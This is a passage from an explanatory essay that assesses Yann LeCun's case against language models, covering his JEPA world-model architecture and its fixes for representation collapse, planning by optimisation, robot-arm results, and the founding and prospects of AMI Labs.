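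Robots come closer to LeCun's dishwasher test. Many of the newest ones run on a vision-language-action model, a network that first learns from text and pictures and is then trained to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* (2025) that a robot with such a model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That robot is well beyond "completely helpless", but its model had also learned from recordings of robots at work, so its success does not show that text was enough.

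Gamble describes two limits of these models. The best training data come from people steering robots by remote control, so the supply depends on how many robots a company owns and the hours its operators can work. A model trained on one robot arm also typically needs a lot of adaptation before it can control another, because it has learned how that arm should move, not what will happen to the objects.

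Suppose engineers overcome these limits and a vision-language-action robot can load the dishwasher in any kitchen. LeCun could say the robot is no longer an LLM, because it has learned from cameras and movements as well as text. That would be a fair defence of his claim about text alone, but not of his description of LLMs as an "off-ramp", since the engineers would have started from an LLM to build the robot.

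The other items on his list are harder to judge. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but LeCun means what the industry calls level five, a car that can drive anywhere a person could. He also wants a machine that learns to drive as quickly as a teenager, which even a level-five car might not do. The cat is the vaguest item. LeCun credits it with a fantastic model of intuitive physics in about 800 million neurons, but there is no agreed test for whether a machine matches it.

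### Could language models help to find what is missing?

Even if LeCun is right about what LLMs lack, they could bring human-level AI closer by speeding up research into how to build what is missing. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models.

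Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested a less routine skill in *TasteVal*. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Choosing a good experiment requires some idea of how it might turn out and what each outcome would mean, so this result is also evidence against LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of their actions.

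How much this could help with world models depends on the work that AI does not speed up. If AI does a share p of the work k times as fast, the project takes

(1 − p) + p/k

of its former time. Suppose that writing code and running experiments make up 70% of the work, and that AI does them five times as fast. The project then takes 44% as long. However fast the AI becomes, the figure cannot fall below 30% unless AI also helps with the rest, which includes deciding what to investigate.

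LeCun comes closest to addressing that remaining part in Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), where he argued that LLMs cannot make scientific discoveries because discovery requires asking new questions, not just answering existing ones. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are discoveries by any ordinary standard, so he was wrong to rule them out. But the most famous of them answered questions that mathematicians had already asked, and people also gave the model in *TasteVal* its tasks.

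LeCun told Gamble that he has worked on learned models of the world for more than 15 years and essentially failed for the first ten, because his systems tried to predict video pixel by pixel. An AI that chose experiments well might have exposed the failure years earlier, but someone would still have had to ask whether pixels were the right thing to predict.

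## What is LeCun building instead, and how well does it work?

Predicting what comes next taught networks a great deal about language, and LeCun spent years hoping it would do the same for video. He explains why it didn't in his conversation with Manyika. A language model can give every word in its vocabulary a probability because the list is finite, but there are far too many possible video frames for that. The number of different colour frames of just 256 by 256 pixels has more than 473,000 digits, and nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over them.

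A network that outputs a single frame has a different problem, because it can blend several possible futures into one image. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun gives the example of a car approaching a fork in the road. If half the cars in the training videos turn left and half turn right, the frame with the smallest average squared error shows a faint car on each road. Video generators avoid this by drawing one possible future at random, so predicting pixels is possible. But they still spend computation on details such as the texture of a carpet or the ripples on a pond, which nobody can predict for long and few plans depend on.

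LeCun's remedy is to predict less detail. He told Manyika that scientists do this all the time. The gas law PV = nRT gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, quantity and temperature, without the positions of its molecules.

### Predicting representations

LeCun's 2022 position paper proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design that learns what to leave out. He claims priority for the way he combines the paper's ideas, but not for the ideas themselves.

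Training uses pairs of related inputs x and y, such as the first seconds of a video and the seconds that follow. One encoder turns x into a representation s(x), and another turns y into s(y). A third network, the predictor, receives only s(x) and estimates s(y). Training adjusts all three networks to reduce the distance between the estimate and the target:

error = ‖Pred(s(x)) − s(y)‖².

Because the encoder of y is also trained, it can learn to drop details that the predictor can't infer. At the fork, it can keep the car's position and speed and drop the trees beside the road. The turn matters too much to drop, so LeCun gives the predictor an extra input z, which might be 0 for left and 1 for right. Varying z produces several distinct futures instead of one blurred average.

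A JEPA becomes a world model when the predictor also receives an action and predicts the representation of the state that follows.

### Collapse and its remedies

The network produces its own targets, which gives it an easy way to cheat. Suppose both encoders output the same list of numbers c for every input. The predictor only has to output c as well, and

error = ‖c − c‖² = 0.

In this failure, called collapse, the network gets a perfect score even though its representation contains nothing about the world. A network that predicts pixels cannot collapse, because its targets are the pixels the camera recorded, which the network cannot change.

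Researchers prevent collapse by adding a second term to the error. LeCun's 2022 paper favours a method called VICReg, which Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. VICReg measures how much each number in the representation varies across a batch of inputs, and adds a penalty of 1 − σ if the number's standard deviation σ falls below 1. An encoder that gives every input the same representation therefore gets the full penalty on every number. The encoder could still avoid this penalty by storing the same information in several numbers, so VICReg also penalises correlations between the numbers.

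Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced these rules with a single one, SIGReg, which pushes the representations towards a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. The shape of a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions is hard to check directly, so SIGReg projects the cloud onto many randomly chosen lines and tests each projection against a one-dimensional bell curve. Cramér and Wold proved that if the projections match on every line, the whole cloud matches. A collapsed encoder fails every test because its points all sit in one place. Balestriero and LeCun also proved that the bell-curve target minimises the worst-case error on later tasks.

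The proof may explain less of the method's success than it seems to. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that SIGReg does not reach its target in practice, and that the target conflicts with the other half of the training error. Their looser rule matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard set of photographs with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. They criticize the choice of target, not the JEPA design, and their own method also keeps representations from collapsing.

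### Planning as optimisation

With a world model, an agent can plan by looking for the actions with the best predicted result. In LeCun's 2022 design, one component proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost function scores them. The program keeps adjusting the actions to lower the cost until the plan stops improving. The agent then carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have planned this way since the 1950s, but LeCun wants the machine to learn the model.

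Suppose an agent stands at 0 on a line and wants to reach 3 in two moves, a₁ and a₂. The moves simply add up. Each one costs half its square, and the agent also pays the square of the distance left at the end:

C = ½a₁² + ½a₂² + (3 − a₁ − a₂)².

At the lowest cost, a tiny change in either move has essentially no effect on the cost, which requires a₁ = 2(3 − a₁ − a₂) and the same for a₂. The two moves are therefore equal, and solving a = 2(3 − 2a) gives a = 1.2. The agent ends at 2.4, for a total cost of 1.8. Going all the way to 3 would raise the total cost to 2.25, because the extra effort adds more to the cost than closing the remaining distance removes.

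A program can find this plan without algebra. It starts with both moves at 0, computes the slope of the cost, and repeatedly changes both moves a little in the direction that lowers the cost. With a step size of 0.1, its guesses for each move are 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 and so on, each one halving the remaining gap to 1.2.

The program revises both moves before the agent makes either. A planner that fixed the first move without considering the second would do worse. It would choose 2, the best single move towards 3, and then two-thirds, for a total cost of about 2.33. A model that writes a plan token by token risks the same mistake. A reasoning model can replace a draft it has written, but it has no built-in procedure for calculating how to improve the draft.

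### Results on robot arms

Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tested the approach on real robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot. They ran the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, using a photograph of the desired result as the goal.

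The arm reached a given position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up the cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with the box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, succeeded at the same pick-and-place tasks in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. The team also tried Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, as a world model in one of the laboratories. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task and took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

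The comparison with Cosmos supports LeCun's claim that generating video is a wasteful way to plan. But it is only one test, with ten trials per task, and the V-JEPA 2 team had to adapt Cosmos for robot control themselves because they knew of no earlier attempt.

Each pick-and-place task lasted 18 steps. People did some of the planning in advance by supplying a photograph of the hand grasping the object and another of the object near its destination. The program switched from one goal to the next on a fixed schedule. In the comparison with Cosmos, both planners looked only one step ahead.

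*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026), a Meta project that LeCun did not co-author, removed the intermediate photographs. The team trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with matching actions. Given one photograph of the final state, the largest model, controlling a Franka arm, grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%.

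For reference, the team also tested π0.5, the robot model that had cleaned kitchens in unfamiliar homes and is built on a language model. It scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same three tasks. Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because π0.5 received written instructions instead of a photograph and had extra training on recordings of this kind of robot. They suspect it failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in those recordings. On pick-and-place, the hardest of the three tasks, π0.5 was still about twice as successful.

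RoboJEPA's most encouraging result for LeCun is that prediction error fell smoothly as the team used more computation. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger models. The same curve suggests that these models are near the lowest error they can reach with their present data and training, so size alone may not be enough for world models either.

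### How these planners compare with LeCun's ideal

V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA use the cross-entropy method instead of calculating a slope like the program in the example. This method draws many random action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results, and draws new ones close to them. It is a form of generate-and-select, repeated over several rounds. LeCun calls generate-and-select "very primitive" when language models do it, but the robot planners judge their candidates with a learned world model, which matters more to him than the search method.

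LeCun's old argument about compounding errors also applies to world models. A world model looks several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in as input, so errors build up, and Assran and colleagues list this among the obstacles to long plans. Zholus and colleagues reduced the build-up by training the model on its own predictions over ten steps. Replanning after each action also helps, because the camera shows where the objects really are.

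### Two smaller models

In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, showed that a JEPA can be trained and used with little computing power. Their model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It learns directly from pixels and uses SIGReg to prevent collapse, which leaves one setting to tune, compared with six for PLDM, the nearest comparable method. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model that relies on a large ready-made image encoder.

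The tests were simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position. LeWorldModel beat both rivals at block-pushing and at controlling a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and both rivals beat LeWorldModel on the easiest task, walking between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest it did worse there because such a simple world has too little variety to match the many-dimensional bell curve that SIGReg requires.

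The researchers also tested whether the model had learned any physics by measuring its prediction error when something impossible happened. The error rose sharply when an object teleported, but rose less, and not significantly, when an object only changed colour. This is what one would hope to see if the model had learned some physics, but the test covered only the small worlds on which it had trained.

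In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) compared a JEPA directly with large language models. They trained a 109-million-parameter JEPA on pairs of text descriptions of the same scene. They then tested whether it grouped texts the way an image model groups the matching pictures, by counting how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models had in common. The JEPA scored 0.184, and Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. On the same collection of texts, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many examples as the JEPA method to reach the same score.

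This is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn how scenes resemble one another. But the test favours a model trained on descriptions of pictures, and even the best score means fewer than two in ten neighbours agree. Balestriero and LeCun say their theory does not cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions.

V-JEPA 2 has also beaten systems built on language models at predicting what a cook in a video will do one second later. The correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Its accuracy fell when it predicted further ahead.

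These experiments measure robot control, short-range prediction and the similarity of representations. None of them tests the general reasoning that LeCun says LLMs lack. A JEPA might one day support such reasoning, but so far LeCun has argued for this without experimental results to show it.

### What is still unsolved

The biggest gap is planning at several levels of detail. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 100-step plans, far too many to search. If a planner could first choose ten subgoals, with ten options for each, and then plan ten steps towards each one, it would face only about 10¹¹ possibilities. In his 2022 paper, LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs to do this, with lower levels predicting the near future in detail and higher levels predicting the distant future roughly. In 2026 he was still telling Manyika that "we would need hierarchical models", and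 Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons as a limitation of their own system.

Another gap is that RoboJEPA doesn't represent uncertainty. It predicts a single next state and has no counterpart to z, the input that was supposed to distinguish the left turn from the right. A single prediction may be enough for a robot arm at a table, where little moves unless the arm moves it, but not for traffic.

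It is also unclear where the goals should come from. In LeCun's 2022 design, engineers build in a fixed set of drives, which might include avoiding damage, curiosity and enjoying human company. The machine cannot change these drives, because its behaviour might drift if it could. The robot experiments use a simpler kind of goal, a photograph of the desired result. Zholus and colleagues made theirs by moving the arm through a set motion and placing the object by hand, so a person had already produced the result that the robot was to achieve. This method would not work for a goal such as curing a disease, because nobody can photograph the cure before finding it. Assran and colleagues suggest stating goals in words, which would give a language model a role in the system.

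### Leaving Meta

Meta reorganised its AI work in the summer of 2025 to catch up in LLMs. It put a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. LeCun, who had founded Meta's research lab FAIR, now reported to Wang. In October the company cut about 600 AI jobs, some at FAIR, and in November LeCun announced he was leaving.

LeCun describes leaving Meta as a scientific choice. At the RAISE Summit he said he left to build world models, Dina reports, and he has argued that Meta and its rivals were heading for a dead end by concentrating on LLMs. Press accounts also stressed his loss of influence in the reorganisation. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that focuses on LLMs has less use for a chief scientist who thinks they will not be enough. But Meta did not abandon his approach, since RoboJEPA appeared almost a year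 after he announced his departure.

LeCun founded AMI Labs in Paris in December 2025 and is its executive chairman. Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. Its first partner is Nabla, which makes software for doctors. In July LeCun told the BBC that AMI would refine its model until the end of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027.

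AMI has published research but has not released a product. Michael Rabbat, its head of world models, who co-wrote *V-JEPA 2*, said in September that AMI was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The October paper on a text JEPA lists AMI among its authors' affiliations and came with code and an online demonstration.

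### Forecasts and financial interests

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects AMI's first public product, model or programming interface in May 2028, with an 80% range from March 2027 to January 2031. It gives a world model a 15% chance of beating the leading LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028. Its median forecast for AMI's valuation at the end of 2027 is $4.5 billion, the same as after the March round, because it sees about an even chance that AMI will not raise money again by then.

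The forecaster admits to believing in LLMs. The 15% estimate is also narrow, because it requires AMI itself to release the winning system and test it against LLMs. A win by Meta or a university would support LeCun's ideas but would not count. LeBrun calls world models complementary to LLMs, so AMI may have little reason to run such a test. AMI could also succeed as a business if LeCun is wrong, since a factory could use a good model of its machinery whether or not LLMs reach human level.

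LeCun now has a financial stake in his thesis. AMI's value depends partly on investors believing that LLMs leave important problems unsolved, while the heads of LLM companies profit from the opposite belief. He published his programme in 2022, more than three years before he had a company to finance, so the money does not explain why he came to hold the view, though it gives him more to lose by abandoning it.
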